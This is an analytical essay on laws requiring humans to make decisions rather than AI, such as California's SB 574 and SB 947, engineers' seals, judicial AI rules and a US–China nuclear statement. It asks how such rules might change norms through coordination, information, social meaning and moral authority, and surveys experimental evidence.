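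Lawyers disagree about what the statute adds. Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) says the meaning of "delegate" is unclear, because a lawyer who asks a chatbot to draft a contract and then edits it might or might not have delegated the practice of law. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* expected the ban to do little to deter lawyers from using AI as a tool, but called the bill an important reminder to verify. Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology called it largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* accepts that this criticism has some force, but argues that a statute is more uniform and enforceable than scattered court rules and signals that standards are rising.

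If Stacy is right, SB 574 is unusually useful for studying expressive effects, because it mostly repeats existing duties. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) noted that an early 2026 version carried no penalties of its own and left enforcement to the courts and the State Bar. A new penalty would therefore be unlikely to explain a change in lawyers' habits after the act. The growing number of fines under the old rules still could, so researchers would need to compare California with states where judges punish invented citations just as often.

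### The engineer's seal

Licensed engineers in the United States stamp their final drawings with a personal seal. They may generally seal only work they prepared themselves or work others prepared under their "responsible charge". The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, to which the state licensing boards belong, defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision".

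Engineers can lose their licences over work that they seal but leave to others. In July 1981, two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. The steel fabricator proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one instead, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, had left the project to a colleague, Daniel Duncan. Missouri revoked both men's licences, and in 1988 an appeal court upheld the decision, ruling that Gillum could not escape responsibility by showing that other people had made the mistakes.

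The same reasoning applies if software rather than a fabricator changes the rods. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered a hypothetical engineer who used AI drafting tools and gave the plans only a cursory review. It found that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge, but it did not object to the tools.

Legislatures wrote the seal requirements without AI in mind, so any reluctance among engineers to delegate design work began as a norm about junior staff and contractors. This could make the norm sturdier than a new one about machines. It also means that a survey finding engineers cautious would be weak evidence of what laws about AI do.

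### Judges

Chinese courts have adopted AI eagerly. Chesterman describes software that shows judges similar past cases and issues an "abnormal judgment warning" if a proposed ruling departs too far from them. A court in Suzhou tried a system that drafted simple criminal judgments, including the sentence, with one click.

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on the use of AI in the judicial system. Under the opinion, AI may assist judges but may not decide cases for them, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges remain responsible for their rulings, and users may stop using the tools at any time. The opinion is a policy instruction to lower courts and sets no specific penalty, but judges have reason to heed the country's highest court. They may also have reason to heed software that warns them when a ruling looks abnormal. A judge can overrule the software,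 but knowing that it has flagged her ruling may still affect how freely she judges.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a similar statement in recital 61, that AI can support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital imposes no duty by itself. The Act's binding articles classify AI that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk and require developers to design it so that people can oversee it, but they do not ban automated judgments.

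Both texts would still make sense if software became more accurate than judges. The Chinese opinion explicitly rules out accuracy as grounds for letting software decide. One reason for doing so, according to Chesterman, is that on some questions people may care less about the answer than about how and why somebody reached it, and whom they can hold to account. An excellent program could predict what a judge would decide, but the losing party would have nobody to blame, criticise or remove from office.

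SB 574 also restricts arbitrators, whom parties appoint to settle disputes privately, from delegating their decisions to generative AI. Arbitrators have no court hierarchy above them, and Reed Smith noted that the early version of the bill specified no penalty for those who delegated. The rule might therefore depend heavily on reputation, since few parties would choose an arbitrator known for letting a chatbot decide.

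### Dismissal

On 30 September 2026 Newsom also signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. No other American state had such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 because he considered it overly broad.

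Under *SB 947* (2026), as published by CalMatters, an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system must "direct a human to corroborate the decision", using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. If the human finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee receives a notice that a human reviewed the decision, with contact details for someone who can tell her more.

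From July 2027, SB 947 will require a manager whose software ranks her team and drafts a dismissal letter to look for evidence that the lowest-ranked employee deserves dismissal. She could give this task to anyone, since the act requires only that the reviewer be "human", with no licence, seniority or training. SB 947 therefore lacks much of what makes a sign-off rule personal. The employer answers for the decision, and the person who corroborated it can remain anonymous to the employee, because the contact person in the notice need not be the reviewer.

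The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If automation saves the firm $400 per dismissal, the state would have to catch four out of five violations for the penalty alone to make them unprofitable. Employers risk more than the penalty, because courts can also order them to stop and can award punitive damages and lawyers' fees. But only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the act. Legislators removed a clause that would have let workers sue, but kept a rule that helps enforcers. Once enforcers show that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the system.

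The public message was much simpler than the act. *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the act, as saying, "No worker should ever be fired or disciplined by a robo boss." He cited the errors and biases of such systems and said AI must remain a tool under human control. The headline of PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026) is closer to the law but omits how little the human has to do. Managers who hear only the slogan may think the act forbids more than it does. That mistake would strengthen the act's expressive effect until their lawyers corrected them.

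### Nuclear weapons

Some statements reserve a decision for humans without creating an enforceable duty. After Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made a similar commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so China's agreement was the main news.

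The statement created no inspections or penalties. It also covered only the decision to use the weapons. Either country could comply with its wording while letting AI analyse radar data, estimate whether an attack was under way and recommend a response, leaving the president a few minutes to accept or reject it.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, but the two sides gave different accounts of the talks. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military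 decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the Lima statement, but it may require less of the people who make them. An officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds is "involved", whereas "control" suggests that she could have chosen differently and knew enough to do so. Officers in either army could find their leaders' expectations in a single sentence from Lima, but the sentences from Shenzhen are incompatible with each other.

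### Which rules should carry the strongest message

The rules differ in their audience, the reason behind them, the severity of the penalty, and whether a profession already polices the norm.

| Rule | Audience | Main reason | Penalty | Existing professional policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Health insurers and their clinicians | Competence, with accountability through a named clinician | Administrative penalties; wilful violation by a health plan is a crime | Of clinicians, but not of insurers |
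| Illinois therapy act | Therapists and anyone selling therapy | Competence | Up to $10,000 per violation | Of therapists, but not of software companies |
| ABA Opinion 512 and signed court filings | Lawyers | Accountability and competence | Court fines and professional discipline | Strong |
| Engineer's seal | Licensed engineers | Accountability and competence | Loss of licence, and lawsuits | Strong |
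| Chinese court opinion, 2022 | Judges and court staff | Accountability | None specified | Strong, through the court hierarchy |
| EU AI Act, recital 61 | Courts and developers of court software | Judicial independence and fair trials | None of its own | Strong among judges |
| California SB 947 | Almost all employers in the state | Competence, with human control | $500 per violation, and possible court orders and damages | Little |
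| US–China statement, 2024 | Two governments and their armed forces | None stated | None | Military chains of command |

Dignity is not the main reason for any of these rules, although it was prominent in the European debates about data protection. McNerney's slogan comes closest to an appeal to dignity, since "robo boss" suggests that there is something degrading about being managed by a machine, even when its decisions are correct.

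If laws work by changing what people believe about one another, a rule should have more influence on a group whose members know that their colleagues have heard it too. Lawyers study the same ethics rules, read about the same colleagues' embarrassing mistakes and appear before the same judges. Employers in California have much less in common. A restaurant owner, for example, may have no idea how her competitors dismiss waiters. SB 947 should therefore have less influence on employers than ethics rules have on lawyers, except perhaps among personnel managers at large firms, who have their own associations and trade press.

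The reason for a sign-off rule matters most for how long its message lasts. People learn from a competence rule that the machine makes mistakes, and they can drop that belief when it stops making them. If an insurer's software came to judge medical necessity better than its physicians, SB 1120 would start to look outdated to anyone who had supported it for accuracy, but a patient who wanted a doctor to answer for the refusal would have as much reason to support it as before. The Chinese opinion should remain convincing for the same reason, and so should the engineer's seal, at least while a program has no licence that can be revoked.

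A severe penalty could strengthen a law's message by showing that the legislature took the matter seriously. Engineers probably learned more from Missouri's decision to revoke two licences than they would have from a small fine. But severity also makes an expressive effect harder to detect, as Uber's fine did for Article 22. SB 947's penalty is only $500, so widespread compliance would suggest an expressive effect, but a manager might also infer from such a low penalty that the state doesn't consider violations serious.

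Professional policing should strengthen a law's message, because colleagues can notice a breach and shame the person responsible. But where a profession already enforces a norm, the law has less to change. Most American lawyers already knew they were responsible for their filings when California passed SB 574, so the law might change little even if every lawyer heard its message. SB 947's message is weaker in nearly every respect, but it has more room to make a difference because it reaches managers who may have no settled view about letting software dismiss people.

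If both countries keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, the Lima statement may have had little to do with it, because neither president had much reason to want a machine to start a nuclear war on its own. Otherwise, the statement looks like a promising case for an expressive effect, since the members of its tiny audience watch each other closely and no penalty could explain their compliance.

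## How a law can move a norm without punishing anyone

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons carries no penalty, so it can change what an officer does only by changing what the officer believes. The same goes for anyone who obeys a human-decision rule when nobody is checking. That person may expect others to act differently now that the rule exists (coordination). They may have learned from it what others approve of, or how risky a practice is (information). The rule may have changed what people infer about someone who acts a certain way (social meaning). Or the person may think a practice is wrong because the law forbids it (moral authority).

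Any of these mechanisms could lead a manager who hears about a law against letting machines dismiss workers to start making those decisions herself. But the mechanisms depend on different conditions, so a law that fails to shift the norm through one may still shift it through another.

### Coordination

Economists who study law usually treat it as a way to fix failures of cooperation, in which each person does better by misbehaving whatever the others do. McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, starts from a different problem, in which a prosecutor tells two suspects in separate cells that he will free them both if they give the same alibi and jail them both if they don't. The suspects want the same thing, but they may still go to jail because neither knows which alibi the other will choose. Threatening them wouldn't help, because what they lack is a reason to expect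 the same alibi from each other.

The economist Thomas Schelling called the option people settle on in such cases a focal point. McAdams argues that a law can create one. If drivers had no convention about which side of the road to use, an unenforced proclamation to keep left might be enough, because a driver who expects oncoming traffic to keep left will want to do the same, whether or not she respects the government or thinks left is better.

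Firms deciding whether to automate dismissals are in a harder position than drivers, because automation may save them money. Suppose two rival warehouse companies each choose whether a manager or a program decides whom to dismiss. The table shows one company's payoffs, where *d* is the extra cost advantage of AI. The other company's payoffs mirror these.

| | Rival keeps human deciders | Rival automates |
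|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps human deciders** | 4 | 0 |
| **Firm automates** | 3 + *d* | 2 + *d* |

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning behind them is plausible. If both firms keep human deciders, workers trust both and neither firm can undercut the other. If only one automates, it saves money and cuts prices while its rival still pays for managers' time, but it gets a bad reputation among workers, who can go to the rival. If both automate, workers have no better employer to go to, but competition forces the firms to pass much of the saving on to customers.

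Let *q* be the probability, in the firm's view, that its rival will keep human deciders. Keeping them then earns the firm 4*q* on average. Automating earns *q*(3 + *d*) + (1 − *q*)(2 + *d*), which simplifies to 2 + *d* + *q*. The firm does better with human deciders if 4*q* is larger than 2 + *d* + *q*, which means that

*q* > (2 + *d*)/3.

If *d* is 0, the threshold is 0.67. A firm that has no idea what its rival will do puts *q* at 0.5 and automates, because it expects to earn 2.5 from automating and 2 from keeping its managers involved. The legislature then declares that a person must decide on dismissals, but sets no penalty, and the firm raises its estimate of *q* to 0.7. It now expects 2.8 from keeping its managers involved and 2.7 from automating, so it keeps them involved. If the rival reasons the same way, both firms guess correctly and earn 4, though neither has changed its opinion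 of the software.

If *d* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.83, and the same declaration doesn't stop either firm from automating. Each firm still expects 2.8 from keeping human deciders, but it now expects 3.2 from automating. After both automate, they learn that the declaration was a poor guide to what the other would do, so they may take less notice of the next one. If *d* is above 1, automating has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. A declaration that changes only what the firms expect of each other then can't prevent automation, even if it makes each firm certain that the other will keep human deciders.

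When *d* is between 1 and 2, the firms would still earn more if both kept human deciders, but each earns more by automating, whatever the other does. McAdams accepts that sanctions may be necessary to solve this ordinary cooperation problem. When *d* is above 2, the firms are better off if both automate, and only others, such as their workers, would want to stop them.

A fine that looks too small to deter anyone can still make a declaration more effective if the declaration has also changed expectations. An expected penalty for automating reduces *d* by the same amount. If *d* is 0.5 and the firm puts *q* at 0.5, the expected penalty has to exceed 1 to change the firm's choice. If the declaration has already raised *q* to 0.7, the expected penalty only has to exceed 0.4.

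McAdams identifies several other conditions that can defeat a focal point, and the game can represent them:

- **An entrenched convention.** If everybody already drives on the right, an unenforced proclamation to drive on the left will probably change nothing. A firm that has watched its rival automate for years might put *q* at 0.1, and raising that to 0.3 would leave it well below any of the thresholds. A human-decision rule therefore has a better chance before automation becomes the usual practice.
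- **A costly failure to coordinate.** Pilots would not trust an unenforced announcement about flight paths, because one pilot's mistake could kill them all. Suppose that keeping human deciders alone would cost the firm 4 instead of earning it nothing, perhaps because it is close to bankruptcy. It would then need *q* to be above 0.86 even if *d* were 0.
- **Unequal payoffs.** AI saves some firms more than others. If *d* is above 1 for 40 percent of a firm's possible rivals, the firm cannot reasonably put *q* above 0.6, so it will automate even if AI gives it no cost advantage of its own.

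A message also has to be public to change expectations of this kind. A manager who reads a statute learns nothing about her rivals unless she thinks they have read it too and expect her to have read it. According to McAdams, law often has an advantage here because newspapers report on new laws and the possibility of a sanction gives people a reason to look them up. A statute can also stand out because it may be the only official statement managers hear amid conflicting advice about AI from consultants, software vendors and professional associations. A law no longer stands out in this way when governments disagree. McAdams suggests that if several local governments endorsed different standards and only one religious leader took a position, people might settle on the leader's choice. A company that operates in California, Britain and Germany now faces three official positions on automated dismissals.

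The game shows only that a declaration could change what firms do, because its payoffs are invented. With other payoffs, the same declaration would be unnecessary or useless. In *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*, a review of McAdams's later book, the legal scholar Eric Posner makes a broader complaint of this kind, recalling that game-theoretic models of social norms "seemed to be able to explain too much". *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) reports some support for the theory from laboratory games, but *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008) concedes that it is exceedingly difficult to test in the field. To apply the theory to dismissals, researchers would need to know at least roughly how large *d* is and what firms believe about their rivals.

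### Who backs down

A law can also coordinate people inside a single firm. Suppose a warehouse worker learns that software has picked her for dismissal. She can insist that her manager consider the case himself, or let it go. The manager can insist on the software's choice, or agree to consider the case. Each wants the other to back down, but both would hate an argument.

McAdams models disputes like this as a game called Hawk–Dove. Someone who insists gets 2 if the other person gives way, but loses 2 if both insist. Someone who gives way gets 1 if the other does too, since they then compromise, and 0 if the other insists. If the worker thinks the manager will give way with probability *r*, she can expect 4*r* − 2 on average from insisting and *r* from giving way, so she should insist if *r* is above two-thirds. The same calculation applies to the manager, so the payoffs don't determine which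 of them should give way.

A human-decision rule could settle it by naming one of them as entitled to a human decision. Both would then expect her to insist on it, so he would give way. McAdams uses the same reasoning to explain how smoking bans can work without police involvement. A smoker in a restaurant may put out his cigarette because he expects the people at the next table to complain, and they complain because they expect him to comply.

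McAdams also cites medieval Iceland, where for several hundred years courts issued judgments that no official enforced. The winner had to enforce the judgment himself with the help of his relatives, but having a judgment made it easier for him to find allies and for the loser's potential allies to decline to help. Similarly, a legal right to a human decision might make a worker's colleagues readier to support her and her manager's superiors more inclined to stay out of the dispute.

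Schauer would still call this social pressure coercion. In *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups* (2017), Nadler presents him as the main opponent of the idea that law has much influence without coercion, and quotes his description of law "outsourcing its coercive power to private actors". She replies that if pressure from other people counts as coercion, so does most of social life, and the word loses its meaning. For laws that reserve decisions for humans, this is largely a dispute about terms. A law's expressive effect excludes the effect of its penalties, and an argument with an angry worker is not a legal penalty.

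The worker's right helps her less if the two sides are unequal. McAdams notes that an exceptionally strong fighter will fight no matter what the other person does. A large employer with a legal department and plenty of applicants may lose nothing in a dispute with one worker, while she worries about her reference. If both know this, the rule gives the employer no reason to back down.

### Information

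In McAdams's second theory, law also affects behaviour by "signaling new information and beliefs", as the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* summarises it. He was already developing this theory in 2000 and later explained it in depth, alongside coordination, in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015).

Some of the information people get from a law is about risk. In Nadler's example, drivers learn from a double yellow line on a mountain road that officials consider it too dangerous to overtake there. A manager might likewise infer from a ban on machine-issued dismissals that legislators have heard about serious mistakes. This would matter most to someone like Anna, who refuses to use the software because she thinks it is inaccurate, and it would matter to her even if no other manager had heard of the law.

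Under McAdams's attitudinal theory, people also learn from legislation what the public approves or disapproves of. Politicians want votes, so they have reason to find out what voters think, and a bill that passes is evidence of what they found. This evidence is most useful when people have misjudged what others think. Nadler gives the example of white people in the American South whose support for racial segregation was weakening in the mid-twentieth century, but who kept quiet because they believed that most others still strongly supported it.

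How much people should learn from a law depends on how likely it was to pass anyway. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50 percent chance that most people disapprove of letting software dismiss workers. She believes that a ban would pass with probability 0.6 if most people disapproved and 0.2 if they didn't. When the ban passes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that most people disapprove:

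(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

Now suppose she thinks lobbying drove the bill, so it had a 40 percent chance of passing if most people disapproved and a 30 percent chance if they didn't. The same calculation gives only a 57 percent chance that most people disapprove. California's AB 1979 and the Illinois therapy law may likewise be weaker evidence of public opinion, since people could see both as protecting jobs.

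If the manager's first bill fails, she should lower her estimate of the chance that most people disapprove from 50 to 33 percent, because the bill was twice as likely to fail if most people didn't disapprove. Campaigners who introduce a human-decision bill and lose may therefore weaken the norm they wanted to strengthen. But a veto like Newsom's in 2025 damages the norm less than a defeat in the legislature, especially since he objected that the bill was too broad.

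People who are already nearly certain of a norm learn little about it from a law. A manager who is 95 percent sure that most people disapprove of delegating a decision to AI would be 98 percent sure after a law bans it. For this reason, most lawyers probably learned little from California's SB 574.

### How others' opinions become pressure

Learning that other people disapprove matters only if the manager cares what they think of her. Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, build an economic model around this concern for reputation. People in the model differ in how much they care about others, and nobody can observe this directly, so they judge one another by what they do. In simplified form, a person does the considerate thing if

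*ve* − *c* + *y* + Δ ≥ 0.

Here *v* is how much she cares, *e* is the weight she gives to the good the act does, *c* is what she gives up by acting, and *y* is any reward she gets or penalty she avoids by acting. The last term, Δ, is her gain in reputation. It equals the difference between the average *v* of people who do the considerate thing and the average *v* of those who don't, multiplied by how much people value their image.

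The gain in reputation depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose ten managers care about their staff to different degrees, with scores of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. If only the lowest scorer leaves dismissals to software, her score is 1 and the other nine average 3.2, a gap of 2.2. If the three lowest scorers leave dismissals to software, they average 1.7 and the other seven average 3.6, so the gap shrinks to 1.9. If everyone except the manager who scores 5 does, the gap returns to 2.2.

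Pressure is therefore strongest when almost everybody behaves considerately, or almost nobody does. Bénabou and Tirole call behaviour "respectable" when only the worst people fail to do it, and "admirable" when almost nobody does it, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. Behaviour in between is "modal", and people can infer little about anyone's character from it. This pattern holds if most people care a moderate amount and few care a great deal or hardly at all.

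Publicising how many managers still make their own decisions could encourage others to do the same or discourage them. If nearly all managers do, news that the number is higher than people thought makes the few who delegate look worse. If hardly any do, the same news makes those who decide for themselves look less exceptional, so others have less to gain by joining them.

Unsupervised dismissals seem closer to the middle, since about two in five of the AI-using managers in the 2026 poll had let software make one. If these answers reflect what managers know about one another, they can infer little about a manager's character from either choice, so her reputation gives her little reason to prefer one. In the model, governments should provide the strongest formal incentives in such cases. A declaration without penalties also has the least existing social pressure to build on here.

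### What people infer from a penalty

Bénabou and Tirole then suppose that the government knows something citizens don't, and that citizens try to infer it from the penalty. If the government can set penalties at no cost to society, it doesn't need to signal what it knows, because penalties alone can produce the behaviour it wants. But penalties are usually costly, so the government has a reason to make people more willing to comply without them.

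Whether this calls for a harsher law depends on what the government knows. Suppose it knows how much people care about others, and that decent behaviour is already the norm. A heavy penalty would suggest that many people need one, so a government that wants to signal confidence in its citizens should choose a lighter penalty than it otherwise would, implying that only a disreputable few would break the rule. If the government instead knows how much harm the practice does, it should choose a heavier penalty, because people who care about the harm will then take that harm more seriously.

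A manager could take SB 947's $500 penalty to mean that California's legislators trust most employers to treat workers decently, or that they think automated dismissals do little harm. The first conclusion would strengthen a norm against automated dismissals, and the second would weaken it. Bénabou and Tirole analyse one unknown at a time, so their model doesn't predict which conclusion managers would draw when they are unsure about both. Legislators can influence this by explaining the law, and McNerney's talk of errors and biases suggested that automated dismissals are harmful. But the model also gives people a reason to discount such explanations, because a government that wants compliance will publicise good news about its citizens' behaviour and keep quiet about bad news.

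A heavy penalty can also weaken the norm outside the area it covers. If large fines for automated dismissals lead managers to conclude that employers in general care little about their workers, the norm may weaken for decisions the law doesn't cover, such as who gets the night shift. Bénabou and Tirole offer this kind of spillover as one explanation for why the public resists economists who recommend incentives for everything.

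According to the same model, nobody can learn from the size of a penalty how closely people watch one another or how much they value reputation, because a government would choose the same penalty whatever it knew about either. A manager therefore could not tell from the penalty whether her colleagues would notice if she left a dismissal to software.

### Social meaning

A taxi driver in Budapest might take offence when a passenger fastened a seat belt, because the passenger seemed to doubt his driving. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig used this example in *The Regulation of Social Meaning* (1995). By social meaning he meant what people in a given place commonly understand an act to mean, whatever the person doing it intends. A passenger who only wanted to be safe could therefore still insult the driver. If the law required seat belts, the driver could no longer be sure that the passenger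 doubted him, since the passenger might simply be obeying the law. Lessig called this blurring of an act's meaning "ambiguation".

A manager at a company that prides itself on using AI may have the passenger's problem. If she insists on deciding each dismissal herself, her boss may think she distrusts technology or is protecting her own job. Suppose 10 of the company's 100 managers insist on this, and eight of them do distrust the software. A boss who assumes that any manager who insists distrusts the software will be right 80 percent of the time. Then a law requires a person to decide, and 40 more managers start doing so, none of whom distrust the software. The boss's assumption would now be right for only 8 of 50 managers, or 16 percent, so he has more reason to see a manager's insistence as ordinary compliance.

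The law also gives an employee an excuse for not delegating a decision to AI. She can tell her boss that she would leave it to the software if the lawyers allowed it, even if that isn't true. Lessig saw a similar benefit in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for some white business owners in the American South. Serving black customers had made them stand out among their white neighbours, but after the act they could say that the law required it. An employer could likewise cite a rule that reserves decisions for humans when refusing a client or investor who wants it to automate faster.

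This mechanism can work even if nobody approves of the law or thinks that others do. But the strength of the excuse depends on how strict the rule is. Under the GDPR, a manager in Dublin can say that the law generally forbids leaving a dismissal to software. British data protection law has generally allowed this with safeguards since February 2026, so her colleague in London has a weaker excuse. His boss can reply that the company will provide the safeguards.

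Obeying the law must also be a respectable reason for acting. In Lessig's example of duelling, a gentleman who refused a challenge for fear of punishment could look as cowardly as one who refused for fear of being shot. Lessig thought that barring duellists from public office was more promising, because a gentleman could then cite his duty to serve when he declined. Similarly, in a company whose founders boast of ignoring regulations, a manager who cites the law may confirm her boss's suspicion that she is timid. She would do better to give a reason he respects, such as the risk of losing a big customer.

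A law does some harm when it blurs the meaning of an act that used to show goodwill. Before the law, a manager who spent an afternoon considering a worker's case showed that she cared about him. Once the law requires her to consider it, he may suspect that she is only following procedure. If some managers took that care partly to get credit for it, the law removes one of their reasons for doing it well.

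### Moral authority

Some people may come to believe that letting software decide a dismissal is wrong because it is illegal. Unlike Carla, who follows a norm because of what other managers do and think, they would have changed their own view of what is right. If that belief lasted, they would be more like David and act on it even if every competitor automated dismissals. Their firms might still overrule them if the savings were large enough.

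This is the most ambitious of the mechanisms and the hardest to separate from everything else that happens when a law passes. Nadler notes that Americans did not always consider drunk driving immoral. Attitudes changed dramatically, but while legislatures were acting, groups such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving were campaigning and the public was learning how much harm drunk drivers did. These influences reinforced one another, so the history cannot show how much the laws changed attitudes simply by being laws.

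People take moral guidance from a lawmaker only if they regard it as legitimate. Nadler reports a great deal of evidence that legitimacy depends on whether authorities use fair procedures, but says it is less clear that legitimacy alone can produce compliance. There is better evidence that people become less willing to obey when they think the law is unjust. In one experiment she describes, participants who supported abortion rights were more likely to steal a borrowed pen after reading about a court case whose outcome went against their convictions. The theft had nothing to do with abortion, which suggests that a decision seen as unjust can damage respect for rules in general. But stealing a pen is trivial, and the result may not carry over to something like a company's dismissal procedure.

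Schauer doubts that people will set aside their own moral judgement because a law they consider mistaken requires it. Nadler thinks he is probably right. A doctor who strongly believes in assisted suicide, but refuses to help a dying patient because it is illegal, is most likely afraid of the consequences. But Nadler argues that such conflicts are rare compared with everyday situations where people have no strong opinion and want to do things properly. Her examples include a small business owner who wonders whether she needs a licence.

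Many managers who have started using AI for personnel decisions may be in that position. They have no settled custom to guide them and perhaps only a vague sense that some uses would be improper. They would be easier to influence than the managers at either extreme, who already have convictions. But they might also treat the rule as one more administrative requirement, with no moral significance.

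The excuse a law provides can weaken its moral authority. According to Nadler, people are more likely to change their attitudes when they see an act as their own choice than when they feel the law forced them into it. A manager who keeps telling her boss that she reviews dismissals only because the lawyers insist may come to believe it. She would then have little reason to continue if the legislature repealed the rule. A manager who had more freedom and chose to review dismissals anyway would find it easier to conclude that she thinks the reviews matter.

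### Whose approval counts

McAdams's information theory assumes that people care what the general public thinks. Nadler objects that they care mostly about the groups they belong to. In a study of Turkish drivers that she cites, those who believed that seat belts save lives were no more likely to wear them, but those who thought that people important to them approved were. American parents in some wealthy Californian communities and some poor rural ones have refused legally required vaccines for their children. They presumably know that most Americans vaccinate, but the people around them approve of refusing.

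Group loyalty can greatly weaken a ban's message. In the earlier example, a ban raised the manager's estimate of the chance that most people disapprove of machine-issued dismissals from 50 to 75 percent. But she mainly wants to know whether other personnel managers disapprove. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that most of them do if the public does, and a 50 percent chance if the public doesn't. The ban then raises her estimate of the chance that most personnel managers disapprove only from 55 to 57.5 percent. If she thinks her profession tends to disagree with the public, so that the two chances are 40 and 60 percent, the ban lowers her estimate from 50 to 45 percent.

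Nadler contrasts smoking laws with gun laws. Smokers in mid-twentieth-century America came from many different backgrounds, so few saw the new restrictions as an attack on people like themselves. Many gun owners do see gun laws that way, and gun sales have risen after mass shootings because buyers expected new restrictions. People could react either way to laws that reserve decisions for humans. Managers are a varied group, and most probably don't see letting software decide whom to fire as part of who they are. But employees at a technology company may take pride in automating everything they can, and they could take a law promoted with slogans about robo bosses as an insult.

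Sometimes people resist a law because they see that it is meant to influence them. American campaigners for taxes on sugary drinks hoped people would learn from the taxes how unhealthy the drinks were. They met strong opposition almost everywhere, much of it from people who thought the government should not influence what they drank. When Philadelphia's mayor proposed such a tax in 2016, he avoided talking about obesity and said the money would pay for nursery schools, parks and libraries. The city council passed it after extending it to diet drinks, which made it look even less like a health measure.

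The mayor's approach suited a tax, which raises the price of a drink whatever people think the tax is for. If a legislature presented a rule reserving dismissal decisions for humans just as blandly, as a way to improve companies' personnel records, managers who dislike being lectured might accept it more readily. But they would have little reason to infer that anyone disapproves of letting software dismiss people.

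## Evidence that laws change what people think others approve of

Suppose a survey found that 70 percent of managers in California thought other managers disapproved of letting software dismiss people, compared with 50 percent in Texas. California has a law against it and Texas doesn't, but the gap would be poor evidence that the law had changed what managers thought. Politicians tend to pass laws that voters already like, so the disapproval may have come before the law.

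We would need the figures from before the law passed to know how much the gap changed. If they were 65 percent in California and 50 percent in Texas, the gap grew by only 5 points. Even those 5 points might have another cause. A scandal about a warehouse whose software fired the wrong people could have turned managers against the practice and persuaded legislators to ban it.

The best studies deal with this problem in three ways. Some compare nearly identical acts on either side of a legal limit, one examines a law that came with almost no warning, and others randomly assign what participants read about a court's rulings.

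### Just inside and just outside the law

*Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2023) studied laws that set an exact numerical limit. A British shopkeeper may sell alcohol to a customer aged 18 years and one month, but not to one aged 17 years and 11 months. Alcohol does both customers about the same harm, so without the law people would have little reason to judge the two sales differently. If they judge them very differently, the law is the most likely cause, even if public opinion led parliament to set the limit at around that age.

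The published experiments involved about 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China. A 2021 working paper version of *Law and Norms* describes the British and Chinese experiments, which had about 5,800 participants. In the main British experiment, people read 15 short stories and rated how appropriate the main character's behaviour was. Five of the stories involved a legal limit, and the character always knew the limit and which side of it they were on. Each participant read only one version of each story, so nobody directly compared the legal and illegal versions of the same act.

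To find out what participants thought other people approved of, the researchers paid them for predicting others' answers accurately. In one version, a participant could win £30 by giving the same rating as most other participants. A weakness of this method is that people might try to match one another by calling everything legal appropriate and everything illegal inappropriate. To address this, another version had one group give their own opinions without any reward for matching, and a later group could win money by guessing the first group's most common answer. The two methods gave similar results.

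The table shows how far the average rating fell when the act became illegal. Ratings run from +1 (very appropriate) to −1 (very inappropriate), and neighbouring answers are about 0.67 apart. The ranges cover the different British samples and methods.

| Act | Just legal | Just illegal | Fall in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult has sex with a younger person | 16 years 1 month | 15 years 11 months | 0.74 to 0.96 |
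| Shopkeeper sells alcohol to a known vandal | 18 years 1 month | 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Traveller brings in undeclared cash | €100 under the limit | €100 over the limit | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Woman drives home after drinking | 0.079% blood alcohol | 0.081% blood alcohol | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Woman drives on a motorway | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

For the first three acts, crossing the legal line lowered ratings by more than a full step on the scale, while equally small changes that stayed on one side of the line barely affected them. The law had less effect on judgements of driving. Among British students, the effect for speeding was too small to distinguish from chance. Among 248 Chinese students, the law had strong effects for undeclared cash and speeding, weaker effects for sex and alcohol, and no clear effect for drink-driving.

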